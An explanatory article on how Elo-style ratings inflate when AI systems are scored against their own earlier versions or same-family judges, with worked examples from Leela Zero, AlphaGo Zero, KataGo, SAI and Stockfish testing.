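# Rating inflation when AI systems are scored against their own lineage

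## How ratings are computed and why they need an outside reference

An Elo rating measures playing strength and is defined so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. In 2018 the open-source Go program Leela Zero had a rating above 12,000 on its own Elo scale. DeepMind had published a rating of 5,185 for its program AlphaGo Zero on a different scale, so the two numbers are not comparable. In the Go forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, chut (2018) asked where a top human player would stand on Leela Zero's scale. Another member replied that the only way to find out was to play actual games against people.

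Developers often score an AI system by letting it play its own earlier versions, or by having a language model of the same family grade its answers. Successive versions of one system form a lineage, as do models of one family from one developer that share data, design or training outputs. Scores from within a lineage are easy to produce and always available. But partly because of how ratings are calculated, these scores can rise faster than the system improves by any outside measure, and sometimes they rise when it does not improve at all.

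### From results to ratings

If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a 200-point lead the exponent is −0.5, 10^−0.5 is 0.316, and E is 1/1.316, or about 76%. Solving for the difference gives the conversion in the other direction: Ra − Rb = 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)). A score of 55% is then worth 400 × log10(0.55/0.45), about 35 points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Small gaps are hard to measure. By the estimate of Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, even a 20-point lead takes hundreds of games to detect reliably.

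The formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry reintroduced in 1952. The model gives each player a positive strength S, and A beats B with probability S_A/(S_A + S_B). A player who wins 75% of the time therefore has three times the opponent's strength. If each player in a row beats the one before it 75% of the time, the strengths run 1, 3, 9, 27. Elo's scale is logarithmic, with S = 10^(R/400), so each of these players is rated about 191 points above the one before. The model also predicts that the last player will beat the first in 27 games out of 28, whether or not the two ever play each other.

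That prediction assumes that one number per player is enough, which is only approximately true. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested this assumption in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and people's votes between chatbots' answers. Their test adds information that would not help prediction if the Bradley-Terry model were correct. It helped in every set, so they rejected the model in all eight. Elo and its close relatives still predicted results better than more elaborate systems in most of the sets. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to sparse data. When each player has few games, a simple model that is somewhat wrong can predict better than a flexible one that has too little data to fit.

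Elo designed his procedure for officials with hand calculators, who needed to update ratings after a tournament without revisiting every earlier game. The new rating is R + K(S − E), where S now stands for the actual score and K is a constant, usually 16 or 32 in chess. The order of the games affects the result. Suppose two players start at 1,400, with K = 32, and win one game each. After the first game the winner has 1,416 and the loser 1,384. The winner of the second game gains slightly more than 16 points for beating a higher-rated player, and finishes about 3 points ahead. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reshuffled 1,000 simulated results between two language models and found the ratings unstable whenever the models were closely matched. Averaging over at least a hundred orderings removed most of the instability.

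Large batches cause a different error. Wise gives the example of a player rated 1,250 who scores 65% over 400 games against an opponent with the same rating. That score corresponds to a lead of about 108 points, but the classic update, with K = 116 and all 400 games in a single batch, produces a rating of 8,210.

The alternative is to fit all the results at once, by finding the ratings that make the recorded results most probable, so that the order of the games doesn't matter. Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, started with game-by-game updates and switched to this kind of fit, using the Bradley-Terry model, in December 2023. It said it switched because it had the complete record of votes and because most models, unlike chess players, do not change from one game to the next. Later, under the name LMArena, the site released an open-source ranking package that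 uses the same kind of fit.

### Why the level stays free

A rating pool is the set of players whose results against each other determine their ratings. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool changes no predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. So games within the pool, however many are played, cannot determine whether three players should be rated 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 or 3,000, 3,200 and 3,400.

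Neither way of computing ratings uses game results to set their overall level. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model requires an extra condition to get a single answer. For example, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, require the ratings to sum to zero. In game-by-game updating with the same K for everyone, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the pool's average stays at its starting value.

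A published rating scale therefore gets its level from a convention. In chess, according to Wise, human beginners start at 1,000. The open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero sets the first network of each training run to 0, and warns that for this reason the ratings on its chart can't be compared even between its own runs. Leela Zero's scale set random play at 0.

An anchor is a fixed reference from outside the lineage, such as a frozen, unrelated opponent, an answer key or blind human labels. It ties a score to something the lineage cannot change. Setting the first network's rating to 0 does not provide an anchor, because that network belongs to the lineage. Random play is outside the lineage, but comparison with it reveals little about a network whose rating depends on a long chain of matches between its predecessors.

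The results must also be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any player to any other. Han and colleagues explain that a finite and unique fit exists only under this condition. Two lineages that have never met break it, and each keeps its own free constant. A new version that beats its predecessor in every game also breaks it. With no loss on record, the most probable gap between the two is infinite, so any finite figure a program prints comes from an added assumption.

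### Three faults that go by the name of inflation

"Rating inflation" can mean that the ratings have all shifted, that the gaps between them are stretched, or that their order is wrong. Suppose three successive versions in a lineage, A, B and C, are rated 2,000, 2,200 and 2,400 in the lineage's own pool. Each version then plays X, a frozen program from outside the lineage that is rated 2,000 on an established list, and the results give the version a rating on that list. The table shows these ratings under each fault, with the expected score against X in brackets.

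| | A | B | C | Gain from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage's own ratings | 2,000 (50%) | 2,200 (76%) | 2,400 (91%) | +400 |
| Listed ratings if the level has shifted | 1,000 (0.3%) | 1,200 (1%) | 1,400 (3%) | +400 |
| Listed ratings if differences are stretched | 2,000 (50%) | 2,100 (64%) | 2,200 (76%) | +200 |
| Listed ratings if the order is reversed | 2,000 (50%) | 2,100 (64%) | 1,900 (36%) | −100 |

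With a shifted level, every rating difference within the lineage is still correct. C really is 400 points better than A, and subtracting 1,000 from each rating fully corrects the scale. The error misleads only readers who compare the lineage's ratings with those from another list, but it can mislead them badly. A program that looks like a ten-to-one favourite against X in fact scores 3%. In the strict sense, inflation is a rise in an internal score that exceeds the gain measured against an anchor, so a shifted level is not inflation.

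Ratings can exaggerate the differences between versions in a lineage, for example by showing a gain of 400 points when an outside anchor shows 200. This can happen in two ways, which need different checks. First, the gains between successive versions A, B and C may not add up. If B beats A 76% of the time and C beats B 76% of the time, the ratings predict that C will beat A 91% of the time, but C may win only 76%. Playing C against A would reveal this without an outside opponent. Second, C may really beat A 91% of the time, but half of its advantage may work only against its relatives. Every result within the lineage is then consistent, so only an outside opponent can reveal the problem.

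Followers of Leela Zero noticed early that self-play, meaning games between copies or versions of the same system, inflated its ratings. In the forum post *LZ's progression*, dfan (2018) observed that adding up a series of self-play rating differences always gives too optimistic a total. dfan left open whether the summing itself was the cause or whether self-play results carry over poorly to other opponents. An older version of the Leela Chess Zero FAQ is closer to the second explanation, saying that self-play tends to exaggerate gains compared with games against other engines.

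When the order is reversed, C ranks as the best version in the lineage's ratings and the worst against the anchor. All the results can be genuine, since wins can be non-transitive, with C beating B, B beating X, and X beating C. Adding a constant to the ratings or rescaling them can't fix this, because giving each player one number ranks the three in a single order, which can't represent a cycle. One outsider isn't enough to diagnose the problem either, since X may happen to be an unusually easy or hard opponent for C. Bill Spight, who once ran a rating system, argued in chut's thread that ratings generalise only when players meet opponents with a wide variety of strengths, and that versions of one program don't offer that variety.

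### Judged text

A comparison between two written answers is like a game. Boubdir and colleagues describe it as a zero-sum contest between language models, and Tang and colleagues treat the votes cast on Arena as results like those of chess or Go. The same rating formula applies, and it still doesn't fix the overall level of the ratings. The situation changes when a language model replaces the human voter.

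A judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, either its own or those of other models. A model-graded benchmark gets its scores from a judge instead of an answer key, a program run or people. In June 2023, Arena published three kinds of score side by side: Elo ratings from 42,000 votes by people, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, and scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 was also one of the models people were voting on at the time. Judges now do more of this work. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that since October a judge has determined whether an AI agent's command-line call failed, replacing a simple set of rules.

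In Go, the rules determine who won, even when both players come from the same lineage. When a model judges the contestants instead, its verdict replaces the game result, and that verdict can be wrong. If the judge comes from the same family as a contestant, the score may reflect what the two have in common rather than what an outsider would find, as it may when a player's opponent comes from its own lineage.

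The three faults reappear in this setting. A judge that scores every answer half a point too high shifts the level but doesn't affect comparisons. Favoring one family is more serious. Suppose that blind human readers split evenly between two models, while a judge related to one of them picks that model 55% of the time. By the conversion above, that model gets a 35-point lead that the readers' choices don't support. If the readers had instead preferred the other model by 52 to 48, the same verdicts would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

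A Bradley-Terry fit can sometimes remove a bias of this kind, as Arena's did with human votes. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Models had an advantage when they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena therefore added a bonus for matching organisations to the rating difference that predicts the score, and estimated the bonus together with the ratings. This works because the same model appears in some contests with the bonus and in others without it.

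When a single judge grades everything, its relatives receive the bonus every time, so the fit cannot separate a bonus of 35 points from 35 points of quality. Removing the bonus and adding 35 points to each relative's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. This offset is like the free constant of the rating pool, but it applies to only one family, so it changes the ranking. More verdicts from the same judge will not determine it. An estimate has to come from an outside source, such as human labels on the same answers.

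## Go programs: AlphaGo Zero's anchored ratings and Leela Zero's unanchored ones

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves and playing against itself. The final 2017 version trained for 40 days on 29 million of these games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gave it a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, a related version that had also learned from human games, was rated 4,858. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144.

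These ratings come from a tournament played at five seconds a move. To tie them to players outside the AlphaGo family, DeepMind held the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go, at values it had published earlier. It also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the results it used to fit the ratings. Silver and colleagues explain that without the human games, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

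Both ties to outside players are near the bottom of the range that matters. AlphaGo Lee is the strongest version with a human result in the fit, and AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above it. Games against the older programs provide little information about that gap, because a program that wins all of them could be 800 points ahead or 2,000. The top of the scale therefore depends mostly on games between AlphaGo versions.

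The 327-point rating gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero, which won 89 of 100 games in a separate match with two hours per player. The result agrees well with the ratings, but both programs come from the same lineage. AlphaGo Master also won all 60 of its online games against top human professionals. Those games are evidence from outside the lineage, but because AlphaGo Master never lost, they give only a lower limit on its lead over those players, about 500 points.

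DeepMind's learning curves, which plot rating against training time, are closer to pure self-play. The curves for the first, three-day run and the 40-day run both come from games between successive versions, plus some games against programs of known rating. DeepMind also compared four network designs by playing them against each other, and attributed a gain of about 600 points to each of two design changes. Those gains were measured within the lineage, so they can't be read as 600-point gains against unrelated programs.

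### Promotion by a 400-game match

Leela Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and volunteers lent their computers to train and test it. Its rating chart began with random play at 0. Whenever a new network replaced the previous one, the project converted its score against that network into a rating difference and added it to the running total. By the time someone on a Go forum asked *How strong is leela zero actually?*, the project's website showed a rating of 15,000.

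The rule for promoting a network, called gating, also came from AlphaGo Zero. Training produces a new candidate network at regular intervals, every 1,000 training steps in AlphaGo Zero's case. The candidate plays 400 games against the current best network. If it wins at least 220 of them (55%), it replaces that network, generates the games for the next round of training, and becomes the opponent for later candidates.

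Silver and colleagues chose the 55% margin "to avoid selecting on noise alone", but the margin reduces this risk without eliminating it. A candidate exactly as strong as the current best will win 200 of 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so 220 wins is two standard deviations above the mean. The forum member jlt calculated in chut's thread that such a candidate will win at least 220 games about once in 39 tries. If it wins exactly 220, it gains 35 points on the chart despite being no stronger. The average candidate that passes this way wins about 223 games and gains 40 points.

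The error is also permanent, because the next network's rating starts from the new total. Bad luck never offsets it, because an equal candidate that happens to win only 180 games fails the test and never appears on the chart.

In the thread *LZ's progression*, a member called moha argued that the chart would still climb even if a bug made every network play at random. Vargo, who ran many of the test matches in the thread, replied that the climb would be so slow as to be almost non-existent. But the arithmetic supports moha. Each candidate would have one chance in 39 of adding about 40 points, so the chart would rise by about one point per candidate on average for as long as testing continued. After 1,000 randomly playing candidates, it would show about 26 promotions and a gain of about 1,000 points.

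Networks that really are stronger get too much credit as well. The same calculation, for candidates with different true leads over the current best, gives these results:

| True lead | Chance of passing | Average credit on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 in 39 | 40 points |
| 8 points | 1 in 15 | 42 points |
| 20 points | 1 in 5 | 44 points |

The charted rating rises by a little over 40 points per promotion, almost regardless of how much the program has improved, so inflation gets worse as progress slows. The chart shows roughly double the true gain when the program improves by 20 points per promotion, and five times the true gain when it improves by 8.

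Matches of this length are noisy. In a test also described in *LZ's progression*, Vargo ran a 400-game match between the same two networks three times, with identical settings. One network scored 33% the first time and 39% the other two times, a difference of about 45 rating points, which is more than the gate's margin.

Removing the gate causes a different kind of error. Leela Chess Zero had stopped gating by November 2018 but still rated each new network by a match against the previous one. *Self Elo* (Borrmann, 2018) simulated a hundred such networks, each truly one point stronger than the last, with 450 games per match. The measured rating rose by the correct 100 points when averaged over many simulations, but individual simulations varied so much that Borrmann called the result a random walk. With the simulation's 40% share of draws, each match has an error of about 13 points, which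 typically accumulates to about 127 points after a hundred matches, more than the real gain.

A participant in that discussion, MathAndreas, thought Leela Zero's gated chart much more useful than this. Trevor G objected that Leela Zero's chart accumulated the same sort of error, except that it was guaranteed to go up. That seems right. Without a gate the errors are as likely to be negative as positive, and with one nearly all of them point upwards. (The chess program Stockfish, which accepts changes by testing them against its current version, has the same selection bias.)

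### The matches against ELF v0

In 2018 Leela Zero's developers could measure it against a strong outside opponent, ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero. Facebook released the trained networks, which Facebook AI (2019) described as a benchmark for other researchers. The first release, ELF v0, stayed frozen while Leela Zero kept changing, so it could serve as an anchor. The project matched successive Leela Zero networks against ELF v0, and a forum member called Uberdude collected the results in chut's thread. The gap in the table below is ELF's rating minus Leela Zero's.

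| Date (2018) | Leela Zero network | Leela Zero's rating | ELF v0's score | Gap | ELF v0's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | #130.5 | 10,730 | 93% | 468 | 11,198 |
| 5 May | #136 | 10,959 | 94% | 485 | 11,444 |
| 20 May | #141 | 11,185 | 90% | 375 | 11,560 |
| 27 June | #151 or #152 | 11,566 or 11,609 | not recorded | 320 or 277 | 11,886 |
| 29 July | #157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 | 11,974 |
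| 30 July | #159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 | 12,080 |
| 16 August | #166 | 12,065 | 74.0% | 182 | 12,247 |
| 25 August | #172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 | 12,382 |

From 4 May to 30 July, Leela Zero gained 1,114 points on its own chart but 232 against ELF, narrowing the gap between them from 468 points to 236. Uberdude concluded that the chart was inflated by a factor of about five. The August matches give a similar factor of 4.7, since by 25 August Leela Zero had gained 1,506 points on the chart and 322 against ELF.

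Vargo was puzzled by the last column, where ELF v0's rating rose by 882 points between 4 May and 30 July even though the network had not changed. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 882 points above another should win more than 99% of their games, but here both ratings belonged to the same network.

ELF's rating rose because the site calculated it by adding ELF's lead over Leela Zero to Leela Zero's own rating. Uberdude described the result as ELF running away as Leela Zero got closer. On 4 May, Leela Zero was rated 10,730 and the site converted ELF's 93% score into a lead of 468 points, which put ELF at 11,198. By 30 July, the lead had shrunk by 232 points to 236, but Leela Zero's rating had risen by 1,114 points to 11,844, so ELF's rating went up to 12,080.

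If the 1,114 points Leela Zero gained had all reflected real improvement, ELF's rating would have stayed at 11,198 and Leela Zero's would have been 646 points higher. ELF would then have won about 2% of the games on 30 July, but it won 79.5%.

Leela Zero was still improving. Uberdude extrapolated from the table that it would match ELF v0 when its own chart showed about 13,000. A member later reported in *Elf OpenGo paper released* a test in which network #200 played ELF v1, a stronger successor of ELF v0, with equal search. ELF v1 won only 33.5% of the games.

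### How firm the factor of five is

The estimate depends on which rows of the table one compares. Counting from 5 May instead of 4 May, and stopping at network #157 on 29 July instead of #159 a day later, gives a chart gain of 847 points against a real gain of 317, a factor of 2.7. The last row matters so much because the project was then changing to larger networks. Network #159, one of the larger ones, was 38 points above #157 on the chart but 68 points below it in the ELF matches. Even on 25 August, the best of the larger networks was only 22 points above #157 in the ELF matches, compared with 430 on the chart.

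Sampling error leaves a similar range. If each match ran to the usual 400 games, the margin of error is roughly 65 points either way for the gap of 468 and roughly 40 for the gap of 236. The real gain up to 30 July is then between 150 and 310 points, and the inflation factor is between 3.6 and 7.

In November 2018 MathAndreas gave a lower estimate of Leela Zero's inflation in Borrmann's thread, a factor of about three, but showed no calculation. Vargo played #157 against ELF with equal thinking time, whereas the project's matches gave each side equal search, and reported in *LZ's progression* that ELF won 13–7, 13–7 and 12–8. ELF therefore won 63% of the 60 games, which implies a gap of about 95 points, compared with 168 in the table. Sixty games are too few to settle much, and the conditions differ, but a smaller remaining gap would mean that Leela Zero had gained more and the chart's ratings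 were less inflated.

ELF also had a weakness that could inflate Leela Zero's score if a match stopped early. It sometimes misjudged ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, and then lost quickly. Uberdude noted in *LZ's progression* that these short games finished first when many games ran in parallel, so Leela Zero's score looked better after 50 games than after the full 400.

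Ladder blunders also affect the results of complete matches. If they lost ELF a few per cent of its games regardless of opponent, even a far weaker Leela Zero would have won those games. The true gap in early May would then have been wider than 468 points, and Leela Zero would have closed more of it than the table shows. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, later said that he expected Leela Zero's own ladder blunders to compress ratings in a similar way.

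ELF was also partly related to Leela Zero, because Leela Zero's training data included ELF's self-play games, as jlt pointed out in chut's thread. A network trained on an opponent's games probably does better against that opponent than against an unfamiliar one. If so, Leela Zero closed the gap to ELF faster than it would have closed the gap to an unrelated program, and the true inflation was higher than the matches against ELF suggest. When ELF's score rose from 93% to 94% in early May despite several promotions, another member, jokkebk, suggested an opposite effect, that Leela Zero's style might be getting closer to ELF's, which would make upsets rarer. A one-point change is well within chance, so the table doesn't show which idea is right.

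Taken together, a factor between three and five seems fair for the summer of 2018. No reasonable choice of rows brings it near one.

### Luck or shared weaknesses

Forum users offered two competing explanations. The user moha thought the main cause was luck, and that the gap between ELF's successive ratings roughly matched the luck that promoted networks had accumulated in their test matches. Bill Spight thought that Leela Zero's versions had improved at skills they all shared, while keeping weaknesses that ELF could exploit but related versions never did. Spight advised stopping self-play for a while and training against ELF.

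Luck alone could account for the whole gap between the charted and real gains. About 28 promotions lie between the first row of the table and #159, so the chart rose about 39 points per promotion, while the ELF matches imply a real gain of about 8. By the gate calculation above, a network that is truly 8 points stronger gets about 42 points when it passes, close to the chart's 39.

However, this only shows that luck would be enough to explain the inflation. A match between a new network and a much older one from the same lineage can help separate the explanations, because it would reveal rating points gained by luck but not a weakness that both networks share.

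Vargo played such a match in May 2018, between a network from 14 May and one from 18 April, eleven promotions earlier. Multiplying the odds from the eleven promotion matches gave the newer network an expected win rate of about 93%, a lead of about 455 points. It won 78 of 100 games, which corresponds to a lead of 220 points. The chart had therefore overstated the gain by a factor of about two, even between networks of the same lineage. With only 100 games, any factor from 1.5 to 3 would be compatible with the result.

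Adding up rating differences could give the wrong total even if each result were measured perfectly. dfan, who had raised this possibility, gave an example in which the total comes out too low. Three players each pick a random whole number, and the higher number wins. Alice picks from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200. Bob beats Alice about 87% of the time and Carol beats Bob equally often, so the Elo formula gives Carol a 98% chance against Alice, but Carol always wins. Spight expected the total to come out too high in a game like Go, which draws on many separate skills. The direction of this error therefore depends on the game, whereas luck in a gated test always inflates the rating.

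The real gain of about 20 points per promotion in Vargo's match also fits the gate calculation, in which a true gain of 20 points is measured as 44. If Leela Zero was still gaining 20 points per promotion over its own ancestors that summer, luck accounts for a factor of about two, and the rest of the factor of five must come from gains that did not carry over to ELF. If progress had slowed to 8 points per promotion, luck accounts for the whole factor of five. A match between #130 and #159 would have largely settled this, but the forum discussion doesn't include one. Luck certainly contributed, and shared weaknesses probably did too, though their effect hasn't been measured.

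### Rating each network against many others

A false gain stays on the chart because only one match ever tests it. MathAndreas proposed playing every new network against a fixed reference network and rating the reference networks against conventional chess engines. The SAI project, a modification of Leela Zero for the small 9×9 board, still compared its networks only with each other, but in many more pairings.

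Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) write in *SAI* that matches between neighbouring networks, as in Leela Zero, are believed to inflate ratings, particularly when combined with gating. In their first training run, which had no gating, the newest network took over after a fixed number of games, usually 2,000, whether or not it was better. In the second run they tried a weak form of gating, in which ten candidates played the previous network and the best one advanced.

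To rate the networks, they matched each one with those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations before and after it. Every fourth network also played a panel of 16 others, and every third played its counterpart from the other training run. This produced about 13,000 pairings among some 1,000 networks, with at least 30 games per pairing. They then fitted the ratings to all of these results at once.

Matches between networks many generations apart reduce the error most. A 30-game match between equal players measures the difference in their ratings with a standard error of about 63 points. Chaining twelve such matches, each between a network and its successor, raises the error to about 220 points. A direct match between the first and last networks brings it back to 63, and the other pairings reduce it further. If a network was lucky against its predecessor, its results against a dozen other opponents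 will be worse than that match predicts, and the fit will lower its rating.

The repair was incomplete. Morandin and colleagues thought the last networks of the second run still looked inflated, possibly because they had mainly played weaker opponents, since no later networks existed. They also found non-transitive cycles, more often among the stronger networks. Extra pairings can reveal these cycles but cannot remove them. A joint fit among SAI networks also cannot reveal a weakness that all of them share.

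KataGo, an open-source Go program whose public training run began in November 2020, uses a similar method on a much larger scale. Volunteers have contributed well over a million games just for rating. Networks play a variety of opponents from the run, not only their predecessors, and both sides use equal amounts of search. The project still warns that its ratings may be mildly inflated because only KataGo networks take part.

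lightvector, who wrote KataGo, explained its rating scale in the thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*. The scale sets random play at 0, and very old networks keep playing new games. If those games show that an early stretch of training added 2,000 points rather than 2,050, every later rating drops by 50. Leela Zero's chart had no such correction.

lightvector also advised trusting only differences between networks within about 300 points of each other. A lead of 1,150 points doesn't mean that anyone has measured odds of 750 to 1. It means that the network beats opponents three to one who beat others three to one, and so on for six steps.

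Choosing the strongest network from a list brings back the selection problem, since the highest rating is probably due partly to luck. KataGo therefore excludes networks whose rating has a standard deviation of 100 points or more, subtracts two standard deviations from each remaining rating, and picks the network with the highest adjusted rating.

One member, ez4u, noticed that the rating of a network chosen in this way had fallen from above 13,250 after about 2,000 games to 13,227 after 3,292, and asked whether the project needed a new definition. lightvector said no, because the network was still among the strongest of its neighbours. Such a fall would be expected if the network had been lucky in its early games and then played more. In Leela Zero, the points gained by luck would have stayed in the network's rating and carried over into the rating of every later network.

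KataGo also has outside results, including wins in more than 80% or 90% of games against various benchmark programs that had much more computing power. These results provide a check on the program's strength but don't set the chart's scale. A high rating and a good record against familiar programs didn't guarantee that KataGo would beat unusual opponents, and it later lost to some that were much weaker.

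Ratings can drift even in a pool of programs by different developers, such as CGOS, a public server where Go programs play each other around the clock. Its code includes a setting that fixes the rating of an anchor, with an old version of GNU Go at 1,800 as the example. In January 2021 Coulom reconnected a version of Crazy Stone with the same neural network and hardware as one that had played there three years before. Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, calculated ratings of 4,065 for the old entry and 3,618 for the new one, a drop of 447 points, although the two should have been nearly the same player.

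Coulom suspected that most of the pool's mid-strength programs had stopped playing. These older programs, which beat GNU Go easily and lost easily to the neural networks, had once connected the two groups. Without them, neural-network programs had to earn their ratings directly against GNU Go and could not climb as high. So a fixed opponent much weaker than the players of interest doesn't hold their ratings steady unless programs of intermediate strength also play.

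In the same discussion, David Wu added that some pairs of programs repeatedly fall into the same opening trap. Perhaps 30% of the games between certain pairs entered one notoriously complicated corner sequence, which one side consistently misplayed. Wu suggested starting games from positions around move 20 of human professional games, with each program playing both colours. That would reduce the effect of a few opening lines, though he did not expect it to fix the ladder problem, which Leela Zero, ELF and SAI all had. He thought it mattered more to keep a variety of programs on the server for years.

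## Chess engines: Stockfish's tests against itself and the public rating lists

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program, far stronger than any human player. Like Leela Zero, it advances by beating its current version. Volunteers lend their computers to Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games between the current program and a copy with one proposed change, known as a patch. Stockfish also has many outside opponents, and several groups of hobbyists publish rating lists that include its releases. Anyone can therefore compare the gains its developers measure with those that others find.

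### How a patch gets in

Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test to decide, as results arrive, when to stop playing games. The test compares the hypothesis that the patch's gain equals a small lower bound with the hypothesis that it equals a larger upper bound, and tracks the ratio of how probable the results are under each. With a 5% error rate at each bound, the patch passes once the ratio reaches about 19 to 1 in its favour and fails once it reaches about 19 to 1 against. A clearly good or bad patch needs relatively few games, while one whose gain lies between the bounds may need a great many.

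The two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours between games. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a test that distinguishes five results per pair of games, from two losses to two wins. An opening that favours White helps each version once, so the result of a pair varies less than the result of two unrelated games, and testing takes substantially less computer time.

Most patches go through two such tests. In the short one, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and in the long one, 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. An example in Stockfish's *Useful data* has bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 rating points for the short test and 0.25 and 1.75 for the long one. With these bounds, a patch that makes the program 1% faster, which adds 1.43 points at the long time control, has a nearly 85% chance of passing the long test.

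The standard formula for these tests reproduces that figure. It gives a patch with no effect a 19% chance of passing the short test and a 2% chance of passing the long one, so about one such patch in 280 passes both. Leela Zero's gate let through an equally strong candidate once in 39 tries. A developer can still retry an idea in slightly different forms, and a worthless idea tried five times has about a 1 in 55 chance of passing. Stockfish's FAQ for Fishtest contributors therefore sets a limit of four or five tries. Developers may also combine patches that narrowly failed and test them again, but only two at a time and only if the patches are trivial.

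### What self-play saves and what it misses

Stockfish relied on matches against itself long before it had this much computing power. In the forum thread *On engine testing again!*, Tord Romstad, one of its founders, agreed that self-play tends to exaggerate the difference between two versions, but considered this an advantage because it makes tiny improvements easier to detect.

Joona Kiiski, another early Stockfish developer, added a statistical argument for direct matches between versions. To compare two versions through outside opponents, each version needs its own set of games, and the errors of the two results combine. If each set is as large as the direct match, the difference has √2 times the error. Matching the direct match's precision therefore takes four times as many games in total. If self-play also doubles the apparent gain, a direct match can detect it with a quarter of the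 games, so testing through outside opponents takes sixteen times as many.

Kiiski had quite often seen a new version beat the old one and then do worse against other engines, especially after changes to how the program searches, and he called self-play "a bit broken compass". Romstad, answering the same concern, said that many self-play improvements taken together had so far always produced a net gain against other engines too. Both developers were choosing between patches, where an exaggerated gain does little harm as long as the test correctly shows which version is stronger.

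Self-play can also understate a gain. In the May 2018 thread *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson described a change that taught the engine Ares to recognise a certain kind of attack on the king. The new version beat the old one by 28 points. CRoberson thought the real gain might be twice that, since the old version never made such attacks and so never tested the new one's defence. Others replied that self-play usually overstates gains, because other opponents are less likely to share the old version's blind spot. Both effects can occur at once. The new Ares gains points by making attacks the old one doesn't recognise, but its better defence adds nothing to its score. Only games against other engines could show which effect is larger.

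### Why the accepted gains add up to too much

According to the FAQ, the estimated gains of accepted patches typically add up to more than the gain measured in a later match against a fixed release. One reason is that the sum includes only the successes, as Leela Zero's chart did, while Fishtest's estimates are unbiased only over all patches, including the failures.

The size of the effect depends on the bounds. With the long test's bounds of 0.25 and 1.75, no patch can pass unless its measured gain is above the midpoint, 1 point, whatever its true value. Treating the test as a random walk that stops at either limit gives these averages:

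| True gain | Chance of passing the long test | Average measured gain if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 in 52 | 2.5 points |
| 1 point | 1 in 2 | 1.9 points |
| 1.75 points | 19 in 20 | 2.3 points |

A worthless patch that passes appears to gain more than a patch truly worth 1.75 points, because it can pass only through a lucky streak that carries it to the limit quickly, and a short test gives a noisy measurement. The table uses raw scores, whereas Fishtest calculates its published estimates from a random-walk model of the test. This should reduce the exaggeration but can't undo the selection of winners. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, shows a patch that passed a test with bounds of 0 and 5 after 4,186 games, with an estimated gain of 13.87 ± 7.58 points. The guide advises against trusting that estimate.

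The other reason is the opening book, the collection of positions from which the test games start. A patch that happens to suit those positions is more likely to pass, and part of its gain may disappear with a different book. The FAQ reports that this bias has turned up several times. It therefore tells developers comparing two books to play the current version against itself with less thinking time for one side, because a match against an older version would favour the book already in use.

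The Stockfish project measures overall progress with regression tests, which are long matches between the development version and a fixed earlier release. The project counts every result, good or bad, so these tests don't favour lucky patches. But the fixed release is itself an older Stockfish, so it can't serve as an anchor from outside the lineage. The website NCM provides a similar check, with the same limitation. Its *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) describes 20,000 games for each development version against Stockfish 14.

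At the end of November 2025, a regression test put the development version 44.8 points above Stockfish 17 on one processor core and 40.5 points above it on eight, each with an error of 1.3 points. The previous test had shown leads of 32 and 29 points. A forum member posted these figures in the thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Jouni, 2025), which opened with a different test of the same version. When Stockfish 18 came out two months later, the Stockfish project announced a gain of up to 46 points over Stockfish 17. For Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026, it announced a gain of up to 44 points over Stockfish 18.

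### The same releases on independent lists

Two independent lists have rated several Stockfish releases under constant conditions. Computer Chess Index (2026) uses three time controls: 8 seconds, 60 seconds or 2 minutes 24 seconds for the game, each with a small increment per move. SCCT (2026) is a small hobby tournament in which most games were between Stockfish releases. The table compares the gains measured by these lists with those Stockfish reported, including 50 points for version 11 and "up to 46" for version 17.

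| Releases | Stockfish | Index, 8 s | Index, 60 s | Index, 2 min 24 s | SCCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 50 | 29 | 61 | 47 | not included |
| 16 to 17 | up to 46 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 25 |
| 17 to 18 | up to 46 | 31 | 10 | 27 | 3 |

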